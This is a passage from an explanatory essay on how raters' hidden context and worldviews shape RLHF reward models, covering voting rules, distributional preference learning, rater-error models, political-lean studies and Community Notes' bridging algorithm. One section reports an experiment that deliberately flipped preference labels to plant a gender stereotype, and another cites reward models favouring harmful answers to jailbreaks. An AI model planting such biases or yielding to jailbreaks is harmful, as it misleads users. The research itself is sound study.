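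What a rater knows can also be hidden context. In Patton and colleagues' study of Chicago tweets, the community raters knew which hand gestures showed disrespect, and the students didn't. If one rater in five recognised such a gesture, a reward model would learn to favour the other four raters' reading. Each rater has one vote, and the one who recognised the gesture has no way to show that their vote rests on better information.

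Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the method works well when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. In that case, training ranks answers by their average value. Careless mistakes may come close to meeting this condition, but differences in worldview don't, because they affect answers about a protest or an election far more than answers about cooking pasta.

With three or more answers, the Borda count can favour an answer that hardly anybody wants. Shirali and colleagues, who extend the result to DPO, illustrate this with summaries of different lengths, but the same numbers can apply to a question of fact. For example, a third of raters might believe protesters blocked a door, a third might believe they didn't, and a third might be unsure, with each group valuing the possible answers as follows:

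| Raters | "They blocked it" | "It is unclear" | "They didn't block it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe they did | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Believe they didn't | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Aren't sure | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On average, the two definite answers are worth 1.33 each and the vague one is worth 1. But the vague answer wins just over 50% of its comparisons with each of them, so it has the highest Borda count, and a policy that picks the top score will always say the matter is unclear. If the footage plainly shows a blockade, that answer is wrong. InstructGPT's instructions warned raters against this kind of false balance in their example about Hillary Clinton, but a reward model can learn it even if every rater in the table follows the instructions.

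The ranking also depends on which answers the developer includes. In another example by Shirali and colleagues, raising a third answer's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. They argue that the natural target for a single model is the average reward across types of people, but show that nobody can learn it from anonymous comparisons. For questions of fact, the average is also a poor target because it gives a false belief more weight when more people hold it, as a vote does.

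Voting rules also give people a reason to vote tactically. Under the Borda count, a voter can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last, whatever they think of the rival. A rater who wants the chatbot to say that protesters blocked the door could therefore rank the vague answer below the flat denial. This would be a kind of expressive responding that also helps the rater get the answer they want, though a single rater among many would have little influence.

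### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, replaces the single score for each answer with a distribution of possible scores. One version learns a mean and a variance, and the other learns the probability of each of several fixed scores. A wide distribution suggests that people would score the answer very differently depending on something missing from the model's input.

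They measure the overall effect of hidden context with

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the answers' mean scores}}{\text{variance of the mean scores} + \text{average variance within answers}}.$$

If $r^2$ is 1, the answers themselves account for all the variation in scores. Lower values leave more to hidden context.

The researchers tested the method on a public dataset in which raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained models on each half separately, and then on both together without revealing which question the raters had answered. With both versions of the method, $r^2$ was lower for the mixture than for either half, which indicated that information was missing from the combined data. The mean-and-variance version gave 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture, and the other version gave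 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

Learning a distribution of scores for each answer can also make a reward model more cautious. An ordinary model trained on both halves of the data scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one for 25% of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a chatbot's safety training. When the researchers instead used a score near the bottom of each answer's distribution, the rate fell to 13% with the better of the two versions. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

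Caution of this kind would do less for factual disputes. In the 70–30 example, each answer has strong supporters and strong opponents, so both the true and the false answer have wide distributions. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its distribution would penalise both and favour an answer that offends nobody, such as a vague one. A developer could still use the distributions to find answers that need checking. But a wide distribution doesn't show whether the raters disagreed about facts or values, because the method starts from the same anonymous comparisons.

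Even the width is partly arbitrary. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, examine models in which each answer has a mean score $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, and answer 1 wins with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by ten leaves this probability unchanged. A 65% preference could come from a gap of 0.39 and a combined spread of 1, or from a gap of 3.9 and a spread of 10. The $r^2$ measure survives this problem, because the multiplication cancels out of it, but the spread of any single answer means little by itself. Fang and colleagues prove that two extra labels for each answer, which record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar for quality, are enough to fix both quantities. In their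 experiments the extra labels came from other reward models and AI judges, which may have picked up mistaken beliefs of their own.

A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it can't represent two camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that more flexible learned distributions have several peaks more often when human raters disagree more strongly about an answer. Two peaks would be good evidence of a divided public, but they could come from disagreement about either a fact or a principle.

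### Correcting errors by comparing raters

If a question has a true answer, developers can try to recover it from several raters' conflicting labels. The classic method is a 1979 model by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. It treats the true label as unknown and gives each rater an error rate for each type of item, such as how often they call a false claim true. The calculation usually starts with a majority vote on every item and uses the winning labels to estimate each rater's error rates. It then reweights the votes using those rates, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

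Weighting can overturn a majority. Say that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, and that true and false claims are equally common. If the best rater calls a claim true and the others call it false, the odds that it is true are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4,$$

or 4 to 1 in favour of the better rater. This is useful when raters vary in care or skill, and it doesn't require anyone to know the correct answers in advance.

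But the method can estimate raters' accuracy only by comparing them with one another. If seven raters share one reading of a set of political videos and three share another, the seven win every majority vote and the three always appear to be wrong. The method then gives the three very high error rates and may even count their "no" as evidence for "yes". As a result, it assigns the majority's reading a higher probability than a simple vote would. It would treat a few well-informed community raters among many students the same way.

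The Dawid–Skene model would also produce a "true" label for a question of taste. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) points out that the model implicitly treats different people's feedback as noisy estimates of a single true preference. If it were used on the blunt and tactful answers, it would treat the people who prefer tact as inaccurate raters.

The reasoning that Coyne uses to defend majority votes on facts comes from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If independent raters are all equally likely to be right, and more likely right than wrong, the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as an odd-numbered panel grows. For five raters who are each right 70% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

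$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84.$$

If the five always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 70%, as it did for the 11 raters in the earlier example.

Most real panels fall in between. If twenty raters form three like-minded blocs of nearly equal size, and the blocs are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time, the same as for three independent people. Adding raters helps only if they make different mistakes from the existing ones. If a shared worldview leaves each rater with only a 40% chance of reading a certain kind of video correctly, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. Even if their remaining errors are independent, a majority of five will be right 32% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time.

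The theorem also assumes that one of the alternatives is objectively correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems. These theorems therefore support a majority vote on whether protesters blocked a door, but not one on whether blocking it was a fair way to protest.

Raters' opinions may not be independent even if the raters never talk to one another. In *Independent opinions?* (2013), Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that independence depends on what causes people's opinions, including evidence they all perceive. Dietrich and List apply the same idea to juries in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. If the evidence is misleading, it can mislead every juror, so a larger jury won't necessarily get closer to the truth.

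Having raters watch the same clip does no harm when they are asked what it shows, because the clip is what they have to describe. But if they are asked what happened at the door, a bad camera angle can mislead a hundred careful raters of every political persuasion, and a second angle would help more than adding another hundred raters.

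## What trained reward models show

In theory, a reward model trained on labels from people who misread a video will score that misreading highly, but this is harder to show in a real model. Most studies start with a finished reward model and find a bias in its scores, which could come from the raters, the pre-training text or the wording of the test. To trace the bias to what raters perceived, researchers would need to change who the raters were, keep everything else the same and ask about facts. No published study seems to have done all of this, but several have done part of it.

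### Models tuned on one group's ratings

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's replies to prompts about gender. Each person rated five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 replies. According to the paper's extended version, the researchers told the chatbot to write some replies as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, so the replies expressed a range of outlooks.

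The groups rated the replies differently:

| Raters | Compared with | How they rated the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 18% less toxic, 20.9% less stereotypically biased |
| Conservatives | Liberals | 27.9% more sensitive, 27% more emotionally aware |
| Black raters | White raters | 58% more sensitive, 44% more emotionally aware |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | 40.6% less helpful |

These percentages probably refer to odds, given the statistical model behind them, so the gaps are smaller than they sound. If half of the women would call a reply toxic, about 45% of the men would.

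The researchers then tuned copies of seven language models on each group's ratings using DPO, which needs no separate reward model. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the results. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives' ratings, and models tuned on White raters' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those tuned on Black raters'. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower on toxicity than those tuned on men's. Each effect appeared only on the scale the researchers had used for training.

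The two copies in each comparison started from the same model, so differences in pre-training can't explain these gaps, but chance might explain some of them. The groups rated the same pool of replies, but each person saw only five, and the 138 Black raters can have covered at most 39% of the pool. If all seven models were trained on the same sets of ratings, any accident in who took part or which replies they saw would have affected all seven, so the agreement between models doesn't show that a new sample of raters would give the same result. Raters also disagreed considerably within each group, with Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranging from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters.

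GPT-4o-mini's automated scores may reflect standards closer to liberals' than to conservatives', a problem like the one with journalists and political news. Conservatives had rated the original replies as more emotionally aware than liberals did, yet the models tuned on conservatives' ratings scored lower for emotional awareness. Those models may have improved by conservatives' standards. The automated scores matched human experts' judgments 85% of the time, but this doesn't help much if the experts shared the same standards. Asking liberals and conservatives to rate both sets of models would have been a better test.

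These ratings also mostly concern tone and offence. Emotional awareness is partly factual, since the instructions defined it as correctly identifying and considering the user's emotions. Factual beliefs may also have affected toxicity ratings. One prompt asked why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid", and the chatbot blamed their upbringing instead of rejecting the premise. A rater who accepted the premise might have found this reply less toxic, but raters weren't asked whether it was accurate. The experiment therefore shows that groups' ratings can change a model, but not whether the groups perceived different things or judged the same things differently.

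The researchers' choices mattered at least as much as the raters' identities. The table shows how far tuning lowered toxicity scores below those of the untuned models when Ali and colleagues used everyone's ratings.

| Treatment of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity (points) |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating, five-point scale | 24.2 |
| Keep every rating, three-point scale | 22.5 |
| Keep every rating, two-point scale | 19.8 |
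| Average the ratings of each reply | 22.9 |
| Majority vote | 15.8 |
| One rater per reply | 14.6 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating outperformed majority voting by 8.4 points, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. The five-point scale outperformed the two-point scale by 4.4 points, about the same as the differences between groups. When the researchers trained for both low toxicity and emotional awareness, the DPO training method reduced toxicity by 15.9 points, while another method, GRPO, reduced it by only 2.0.

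Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. The amount of data could explain part of the result, because keeping every rating gave the model 5,475 toxicity ratings, while requiring unanimous agreement probably left only about 260 replies. Averaging is a more informative comparison because it leaves one label per reply, as majority voting does. It did almost as well as keeping every rating, so retaining information about dissent, which a majority vote discards, may matter more than keeping each rater's label separate.

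### A bias planted in the labels

Researchers can trace a bias through training more easily if they introduce it themselves. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started with preference labels from language models. In some comparisons, the models had to recommend either a job mostly done by women or one mostly done by men to a person. The researchers flipped a growing share of the labels to favour the stereotypical job and trained ordinary reward models on the result. They then used each reward model to pick the highest-scoring answers from a fixed set and fine-tuned a language model on those answers.

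As more labels were flipped, the final model more often recommended stereotypical jobs to people whose descriptions differed only in names and pronouns. It also recommended more stereotypical films, although all the training examples were about jobs. Only the labels had changed, so they must have caused the bias.

This confirms that a consistent slant in labels can pass through a reward model and spread to a new subject. But real raters are much less consistent. A shared misperception might affect only a few topics and some members of a group, and other raters' labels would partly offset it. Gaebler and colleagues also found that the slant barely passed through when the reward model could only combine scores on a fixed list of criteria. One criterion recorded whether an answer treated men and women differently, but none recorded which sex it favoured, so the model had no direct way to learn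 the stereotype.

### Truth labels and political lean

A reward model can also develop a political lean after training on labels that have almost nothing to do with politics. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. They first tested three published reward models trained on ordinary preference data, and all three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

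Preference data mix many goals, so the researchers then trained new reward models solely to score true statements above false ones. Of the four datasets they used, TruthfulQA contains questions that language models tend to answer falsely, FEVER contains claims about people and things from Wikipedia, SciQ covers science, and the last contains 4,000 very simple truths and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. For each dataset, they trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with no earlier preference training, and repeated each run five times with different training examples. Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the lean was usually stronger in larger models.

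Fulay and colleagues checked two possible explanations for the reward models' political lean. The first was that the datasets contained political examples. The researchers searched for these with keywords and GPT-3.5, found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. The second was style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for example, a reward model might learn to give lower scores to statements containing that word. To test this, the researchers trained a simple model that looked only at short sequences of words. Its lean resembled that of the larger models on the machine-written facts, but not on the other three datasets.

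The political lean varied by topic. Each number in the table is the researchers' estimate of the general lean plus their adjustment for that topic. Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher. The two kinds of model use different scales, so the sizes are comparable only within a column.

| Topic | Published reward models | Truth-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
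| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Healthcare | −0.54 | +0.02 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |

The truth-trained reward models leaned left more than three times as strongly on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, as on climate change, where the two sides dispute well-established facts. On the death penalty, they favoured the right. If the models leaned left because left-leaning statements are more often true, the lean should be largest on topics like climate change. A difference in accuracy may explain some of the lean, but it fits this pattern poorly.

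Raters' politics is no better supported as an explanation, because the experiment never varied the raters. People's outlooks may have influenced which facts they chose for these datasets and which they labeled true, but Fulay and colleagues had no version made by people with different outlooks for comparison. The Pythia models may already have associated the language of textbooks and encyclopedias with left-leaning positions. Larger models learn more such associations, which would fit the trend with size. GPT-3.5 may also have written the left-leaning statements in a more factual tone. Training on the same data with the true and false labels swapped would help narrow down the cause, because a lean that depends on the labels should reverse.

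*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues instead that the usual goals of training, including harmlessness, already contain assumptions close to left-wing or liberal principles. If so, even conservative raters who followed the instructions could produce a left-leaning reward model. This might account for the three published models, but it explains less about models trained only to recognise true statements.

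### Whose opinions reward models match

If reward models absorb their raters' opinions, their scores should resemble the views of some groups more than others. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven published reward models with Americans' answers to 493 survey questions, broken down into 60 demographic groups. For each question, the reward model scored every possible answer $c$, and Elle turned the scores into shares:

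$$P(c) = \frac{e^{r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(c')}}.$$

Elle then measured how closely the model's shares matched a group's actual answers. For a question with $N$ ordered answers, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", the match is $1 - d/(N-1)$, where $d$ is the average number of steps that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose there are four answers, the model puts all its weight on the first, and a group splits evenly between the first and second. Half the weight has to move one step, so $d$ is 0.5 and the match is 0.83.

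The seven models matched less-educated people from the American South best. People earning under $30,000 and people who supported neither major party also ranked high, while people with more extreme political views ranked low. The order of the groups was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was highest for income groups (0.91) and parties (0.83) and much lower for ethnic groups (0.30). The overall match with people varied mainly by model, ranging from 0.73 to 0.93 for all respondents on PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings from many countries.

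Less-educated Southerners probably didn't supply most of the training labels. Most of the InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey had degrees and few were American, but they didn't label the data for these seven models. Elle had no information about the people who did, so the results can't show whether any model matched its own raters.

The ranking might instead reflect how divided each group is. If a reward model scores both answers to a yes-or-no question equally, a group that splits 60–40 has a match of 0.9, and a group that splits 90–10 has a match of 0.6, whichever side it favours. Reward models with no preference between answers to political questions would therefore match divided groups best, and would all rank the groups in much the same order. This fits the low ranking of people with extreme views. Elle reasons that if the models' preferences were independent, every group would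 have about the same average rank, but that is true only if the groups are equally divided.

The results also don't fit well with those of Fulay and colleagues. Both studies tested UltraRM and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The two models gave higher scores to left-leaning statements in Fulay and colleagues' study, but here they belonged to a set that best matched the views of less-educated Southerners. Conclusions about whose views a reward model represents evidently depend a lot on the test.

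Elle's tests of stereotypes come closer to factual judgment. In one, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is "unknown", unless the text adds that the Christian confessed. Two of the seven reward models tended to score the stereotyped answer highest, two others tended to favour "unknown", and UltraRM did well. A chatbot trained on a reward model that favours the stereotyped answer could learn to misread such texts. But the models differed in their starting points and training data, so the errors can't be traced to raters.

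Elle also tried to steer the reward models by describing a person before each question. The description was a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, or an answered survey question about identity. Most models matched the group better without any description, and the effects were small (0.06 to 0.15 on a standard scale). Raters' views may still influence the scores. Preference data rarely include the rater's identity, so the models had little chance to learn which opinions went with which people.

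### What the base model contributes

Reward models usually start as copies of a language model, known as the base model, and may keep some of its biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, the team had found that a Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored variations of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

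The difference also appeared more widely. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while Gemma-based models did the same for words about relationships, such as "friends". The pattern reversed when the models were asked about the worst thing ever. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave these words, even in versions that had only been pre-trained.

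The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed only until about a third of the way through training. But with training sets of roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, the gap largely disappeared, although models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. Another team's pair of reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because the training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

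A Llama-based reward model's preference for "Freedom" probably came from its base model rather than from libertarian raters. The political lean in Fulay and colleagues' truth-trained models may also come from their base model, since all of them started from Pythia. Christian and colleagues note that the source of that lean was left open. Their tests used one-word answers about values, so they show that a reward model can inherit a leaning from its base model, but not that Pythia's leaning explains the political one. In the earlier comparison of ten reward models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how differently they ranked words, so training data could still have a substantial effect.

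Later training can also change how a model judges facts. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) asked language models whether claims from PolitiFact were true, and varied the job of the person who had supposedly posted each claim. Two of the models were trained from the same Llama base, one by Meta and the other with Tülu 3, an openly published recipe. Meta's version was no more likely than the base to judge claims false when the poster had a lower-status job, while the Tülu 3 version was more likely to do so by less than one percentage point.

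More than half of that change had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations before it learns from preferences. In another model trained with a similar recipe, all of the change in verdict probabilities had appeared by then. A bias in factual verdicts can therefore enter after pre-training without coming from the people who compare answers. Such a bias is also easy to avoid, since none of the seven commercial models that AlDahoul and Zaki tested in October 2026 doubted lower-status posters more.

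### The missing experiment

A direct test would have two groups of raters with known worldviews judge the same set of factual claims. Researchers would train a separate reward model on each group's labels, with the same base model and settings, and then compare the two reward models on new factual questions with known answers. If the models scored different answers highest, and each model's errors tended to resemble those of its own raters, that would be good evidence that the raters' perceptions had influenced the scores.

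Two reward models will differ a little by chance, so the researchers would also need to train pairs of models on random mixtures of raters. Disagreement between the groups' models would be evidence of a group difference only if it clearly exceeded the disagreement within the random pairs. Raters should also judge an answer's factual accuracy separately from whether they prefer it. Otherwise, the groups' models might differ because one group disliked an answer's tone.

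The researchers can't randomly assign raters' worldviews, but they could use a technique from *They Saw a Protest* and tell half of each group a different story about the same footage. They could then train four reward models, one for each combination of group and story. If the training examples left out the story, how strictly a group generally applies the word "blocked" couldn't explain a difference between its two models.

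The choice of claims would matter a great deal. Suppose every juror in *They Saw a Protest* who heard the abortion story preferred the answer that matched what they reported, and a separate reward model was trained on each cultural group's preferences. The models for egalitarian individualists and hierarchical communitarians would then give opposite answers about whether the protesters blocked pedestrians. Among egalitarian individualists, 76% reported blocking, so their model would score "they blocked pedestrians" 1.15 points above the opposite answer. Among hierarchical communitarians, 39% did, so their model would score it 0.45 points below.

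In the Women's March results, by contrast, about 86% of Trump supporters and 95% of the others correctly reported no broken windows, so both reward models would favour the right answer, by 1.8 and 2.9 points respectively. Because both models would have the same top answer, a study would also have to compare how strongly each model favours it to find a difference.

Resnick and colleagues have already collected liberals' and conservatives' ratings of 374 news articles, and researchers could train a separate reward model on each group's ratings. This would be a useful pilot, but 374 articles are very few for learning patterns that carry over to new topics. A rating of a whole article also doesn't show which of its claims the rater disbelieved.

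The closest published experiment uses opinion questions and simulated raters. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) tuned two copies of the same language model with DPO. The simulated users were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans for one copy, and the reverse for the other. Each user preferred whichever available answer to a survey question had the most support in their party. The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely.

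The copies chose different answers to 12% of the questions for Mistral-7B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 41% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In all five runs with each model, the differences went in the expected political direction on average. The Qwen copies still disagreed on about 40% of questions in a subject area left out of training, but the political lean carried over less reliably in the other two models. With gentler training, the Qwen and Mistral copies disagreed on only 3% to 4% of questions.

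Törnberg and colleagues didn't train pairs of these models on the same mix of users, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance. A side experiment with a smaller Qwen model gives a rough idea of how much. Two copies of that model disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned from its own audience, and on 3.8% when both learned from the whole population.

In another test, the researchers included the user's party in every training example. After this training, Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19% to 24% of new questions, while Qwen did so for 3% to 4%. Each result comes from a single run, but the Mistral result suggests that Elle's descriptions might have worked better if the reward models had been trained with raters' identities.

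Real raters would probably produce smaller differences. The simulated Democrats all agreed with one another on how to rank the answers, as did the simulated Republicans, whereas the liberals and conservatives in Ali and colleagues' study often disagreed within their own groups. Survey opinions are also mostly value judgments, so the experiment doesn't show that a difference in perceived facts would spread in the same way.

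An informal test tuned a very small model on neutral conversations rated by people in the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico. It found no reliable tendency for the model to match the opinions of the raters' own country, but with only about 600 comparisons per country, it could easily have missed one.

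## Ways of collecting and combining labels

Because preference labels don't show why raters disagree, developers may need to ask different questions and recruit different raters. They can also replace majority voting with other rules for combining the answers.

### Separate questions for fact and value

Coyne proposes separating the dimensions of a judgment and giving each one its own raters, instructions and method of combining labels. He points out that even "helpful" covers several qualities, including correctness and verbosity. Raters might judge whether an answer is true, given what they know, when the label concerns a fact, and whether most people would find the answer offensive when it concerns a community's standards.

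For the protest video, a form could ask whether anyone who tried to enter failed to get in, whether the police may clear a blockade, and which answer is better. Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev still split two against two on the last question. But three of the four saw a blockade and three think the police may clear one, which together favour answer A. If Carla drops out, two of the remaining three still say yes to each of the first two questions, but two of the three prefer answer B.

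Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The answers to the separate questions are the better guide, because the developer can correct Ben's answer if he is wrong without changing Dev's opinion.

Coyne cites a 2024 comparison by Hamish Ivison and colleagues in which labels for separate aspects of an answer outperformed overall labels. He concedes that someone still has to decide how much each aspect counts. With a single overall label, each rater makes that decision privately.

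It can also be hard to agree on which questions are factual. For *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), two people independently judged whether existing fact-checking notes applied to new posts, and they disagreed on 48 of 186 note-post pairs. In 14 of those, they differed mainly on whether the post made a relevant factual claim or only expressed something like an opinion. Another 13 came from reading or attention errors. Half of the 48 disagreements involved two notes, so the problem may be concentrated in a few ambiguous items, which a developer could find in a pilot and reword.

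Asking about facts separately can change the answers too, as Balagopalan and colleagues found when people reported features without knowing the rule.

### Choosing who answers

Once questions of fact are separated from questions of community standards, different people can answer them. Coyne argues that raters of facts need some credential, such as expertise or first-hand knowledge, while raters of community standards should represent the community. He also distinguishes a representative pool from a diverse one. If one person in a hundred recognises a gang's hand sign, a representative panel of 20 will probably contain nobody who recognises it, whereas a diverse panel would include several such people on purpose.

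Many political claims have no obvious expert to judge them, so a developer might instead balance the rater pool by party. Critics could object that this gives false claims equal standing with true ones, but it only gives the parties equal votes, and some claims can still win far more of those votes than others. If a share $a$ of one side and a share $b$ of the other recognise that a claim is true, a large balanced pool will label it true by majority vote whenever $a + b$ is more than 1. A true claim therefore passes if 90% of one side and 20% of the other accept it. It fails if the second share drops to 5%, so balancing doesn't protect a truth that one side rejects almost unanimously.

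A pool drawn only from the better-informed side would label that claim correctly, but the developer would have to know in advance which side that was. Allen and colleagues found little advantage in using only Democrats as raters, at least for American news.

Experts' outlooks can shape labels too. In Resnick and colleagues' data, how far conservatives fell short of the professional standard depended partly on which professionals set it. A developer can reduce this risk by hiring several experts with different politics and asking each to cite evidence that others can check. If the experts agree, it is harder to attribute the result to one outlook. If they don't, the developer can leave the item out of training or record it as disputed.

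Who counts as an expert also depends on the question. The community raters were the experts on the gestures in the tweets that Patton and colleagues studied, but a pharmacist would be a better choice for a question about a drug dose.

### Asking raters to predict other people's answers

A developer who can't afford a balanced pool of raters can ask each rater to predict how a balanced pool would answer. Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024), in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, tested this in two experiments with 810 Democrats and 780 Republicans. Participants read a definition of an argument and short statements on topics such as abortion and gun control. They rated from 0 to 1 how far they agreed that each statement was an argument, whether or not it persuaded them.

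In the first experiment, participants then estimated a range for the average answer of about 1,000 people, half from each party. Half of the participants could earn a bonus for a range that was narrow and correct. In the second experiment, everyone gave one range for Democrats and another for Republicans, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. The table shows the gap between the parties' median answers.

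| Experiment and statements | Own judgments | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| First, left-leaning | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| First, right-leaning | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Second, left-leaning | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Second, right-leaning | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The bonus made no notable difference. Predictions also varied much less from person to person, which makes them useful for small panels. With fewer than 19 raters per statement, the average prediction was closer to the whole sample's average judgment than the average of the raters' own judgments was. When all the raters belonged to one party, this held up to about 40 raters.

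Participants in the second experiment moved their predictions in opposite directions for the two parties, so the gap didn't close merely because people guessed the middle of the scale. But they exaggerated how partisan other people were. In the first experiment, judgments of the left-leaning statements averaged about 0.67, and predictions about 0.58.

Asking for predictions has a more serious problem when the labels are factual. It estimates what a population thinks, so it is only as good a guide to the facts as the population is. Jakobsen and colleagues had chosen only statements that met their own definition of an argument, so by their standard the right answer was near 1 every time. For the left-leaning statements, asking for predictions brought the two parties' answers closer together but moved both further from the right answer.

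If developers kept only raters' predictions of what most people would say, they would lose local knowledge most of all. A community rater might recognise a gesture as hostile but correctly predict that most people would see an ordinary pose, and the predicted label would then discard what the rater knew. Keeping both the rater's own answer and the prediction avoids this. If a rater says "hostile" but expects others to say "harmless", the item is worth investigating.

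The experiments used only statements that had divided the parties in a pilot, and the researchers didn't train a model on the labels. Nobody seems to have tested the method on judgments about whether a claim is true or what a video shows.

### Community Notes

The largest working system that looks for agreement across viewpoints is Community Notes, on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X originally displayed notes that a high enough share of raters found helpful. On 28 February 2022, it replaced that rule with a "bridging" algorithm, which requires a note to have support from people who usually disagree. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) examines what happened after the change.

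The algorithm treats the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is a general baseline, $i_u$ is the rater's tendency to call notes helpful, and $i_n$ is the note term, which serves as the note's score. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a spectrum of viewpoints. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ. The algorithm infers these factors from how similarly people rate the same notes, without being given anyone's politics.

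Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the quantity that the algorithm minimises to find all these numbers:

$$\sum_{u,n}(r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2 + \lambda_u\sum_u (i_u^2+f_u^2) + \lambda_n\sum_n (i_n^2+f_n^2).$$

The first sum measures how far the predictions are from the actual ratings. The other two penalise large terms, so the algorithm makes the terms only as large as the ratings require. In the version the paper describes, X displays a note if its term is at least 0.40.

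Suppose, for illustration, that 80 raters have a factor of +1 and 20 have a factor of −1. The baseline is 0.3, no rater is unusually generous or strict, and the penalties are very small. If a share $a$ of the larger side and a share $b$ of the smaller side call a note helpful and the rest call it unhelpful, the best fit satisfies

$$0.3 + i_n + f_n = a, \qquad 0.3 + i_n - f_n = b.$$

Adding the equations gives $i_n = \frac{a+b}{2} - 0.3$, which does not depend on the sizes of the two sides. The table compares this result with the old rule, which Bertani and colleagues reconstruct as requiring at least 84% helpful ratings.

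| Note | Larger side | Smaller side | All raters | Note term | Old rule | Bridging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 84% | 0.30 | Shown | Not shown |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 80% | 0.58 | Not shown | Shown |
| 3 | 100% | No ratings | 100% | 0.35 | Shown | Not shown |

The first note has more support overall than the second, but the model attributes much of it to the raters' viewpoint. For the third note, the ratings determine only the sum, $i_n + f_n = 0.7$. The penalty is smallest when both terms are 0.35, so even unanimous support from one side isn't enough.

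The two sides' shares must add up to at least 1.4 to reach 0.40 in this example, whereas a balanced majority vote needs a total of just over 1. The first note would therefore win a balanced vote but still not appear. This protects readers from one side's mistake if the note is false, but lets the other side's denial suppress the note if it is true.

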